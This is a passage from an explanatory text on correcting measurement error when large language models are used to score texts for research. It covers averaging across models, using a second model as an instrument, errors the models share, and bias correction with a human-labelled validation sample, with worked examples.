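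Averaging over several set-ups is usually better than choosing one blindly. Messing compared LLM classifications of 50 responses about state institutions with the majority view of nine people. Single combinations of model, prompt and temperature matched the majority view 77.7% of the time on average, with a range from 66% to 84%. Averaging over models and temperatures gave 80%, better than 73% of the single combinations. Some single combinations did better than the averaged classifications, but a researcher would need human labels to know which.

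Another remedy is to use a second model's score as an *instrument*, a variable that helps isolate the true part of the first. If *X*₁ = *T* + *e*₁ and *X*₂ = *T* + *e*₂, the estimate is

$$\frac{\text{cov}(X_2, y)}{\text{cov}(X_2, X_1)} = \frac{\beta\,\text{var}(T)}{\text{var}(T)} = \beta$$

The errors drop out because the first model's errors are unrelated to the second's, and neither set is related to *T* or *u*. The method corrects for attenuation without a separate estimate of reliability. It still works if the second model uses a wider scale, since the difference in scale cancels out.

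But any error the two models share adds its variance to the denominator. In the example with 40% truth and 30% shared error, the instrument gives 0.40 / 0.70 = 0.57, the same as dividing by the ICC. Studies have found substantial error correlations even between models from different companies, so a second LLM is a doubtful instrument.

Data that seem independent of GPT-4's ratings can have the same problem. Mouchel and colleagues point out that Anthropic's published measure of how much people use Claude for each job task is zero for any task that GPT-4 rated as unexposed, however often people use Claude for it. If a study uses this measure as an instrument for GPT-4's exposure scores, GPT-4's errors affect both variables.

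### Correcting with a human-labelled sample

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, recommend measuring the errors directly. The researcher specifies the procedure they would use with unlimited time and money, such as careful reading by an expert, and applies it to a small sample. Comparing the results with the LLM's scores shows how large the errors are and what they are related to. Ludwig and colleagues found that, without such a sample, the choice of model or prompt could change the size, sign and significance of estimates in applications to finance and politics.

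For an average, the correction is simple:

$$\text{corrected mean} = \text{mean LLM score for all items} + \text{mean of (human} - \text{LLM) in the sample}$$

Suppose an LLM scores 10,000 texts and an expert scores a random 200 of them. The standard deviation is 15 points for the scores and 5 points for the LLM's errors. The mean of the expert's scores alone would have a standard error of 15 / √200, or 1.06 points. The corrected mean has a standard error of about √(5²/200 + 15²/10,000), or 0.38 points, which would take about 1,500 expert scores to match without the LLM. If the LLM's errors also had a standard deviation of 15 points, the gain would disappear.

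The same approach can correct the slope with the wrong sign. In the full data, the covariance between the LLM's scores and employment growth is +0.2 and the variance of the scores is 2. A large enough validation sample would show that the covariance is 0.4 too high and the variance 1 too high, so the corrected slope is (0.2 − 0.4) / (2 − 1), or −0.2. Unlike averaging or an instrument, this works even when every model shares the errors and they are related to the outcome. However, the correction is imprecise when the validation sample is small.

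The method depends on a procedure the researcher trusts. For the topic of a parliamentary bill, careful reading is probably enough. For exposure to AI, an expert's rating is another forecast of what AI can do, so it would be better to time people doing a sample of the tasks with and without AI. That is expensive, but it would measure what raters use the rubric to estimate.

Human labels also contain errors. *Correcting Toward the Wrong Target* (2025) shows that if these errors are random, the correction recovers the slope that the human labels would give, which is too close to zero because the labels are not perfectly reliable. A larger validation sample doesn't remove this bias. In 10,489 television advertisements, the uncorrected LLM scores sometimes gave a coefficient closer to the reliability-adjusted estimate than the human labels did, especially for the features on which people disagreed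 most.

Averaging more raters per item can reduce this problem. Messing's nine coders had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.38, but their combined rating had an ICC of 0.85. If these figures are taken as reliabilities, correcting towards one coder's ratings would turn a true slope of 1 into 0.38, while correcting towards the average of all nine would give 0.85. *Correcting Toward the Wrong Target* instead proposes using a second independent rater as an instrument. Two people who work separately suit this better than two LLMs, but the method still fails if both make the same mistake, for example because of misleading coding instructions.
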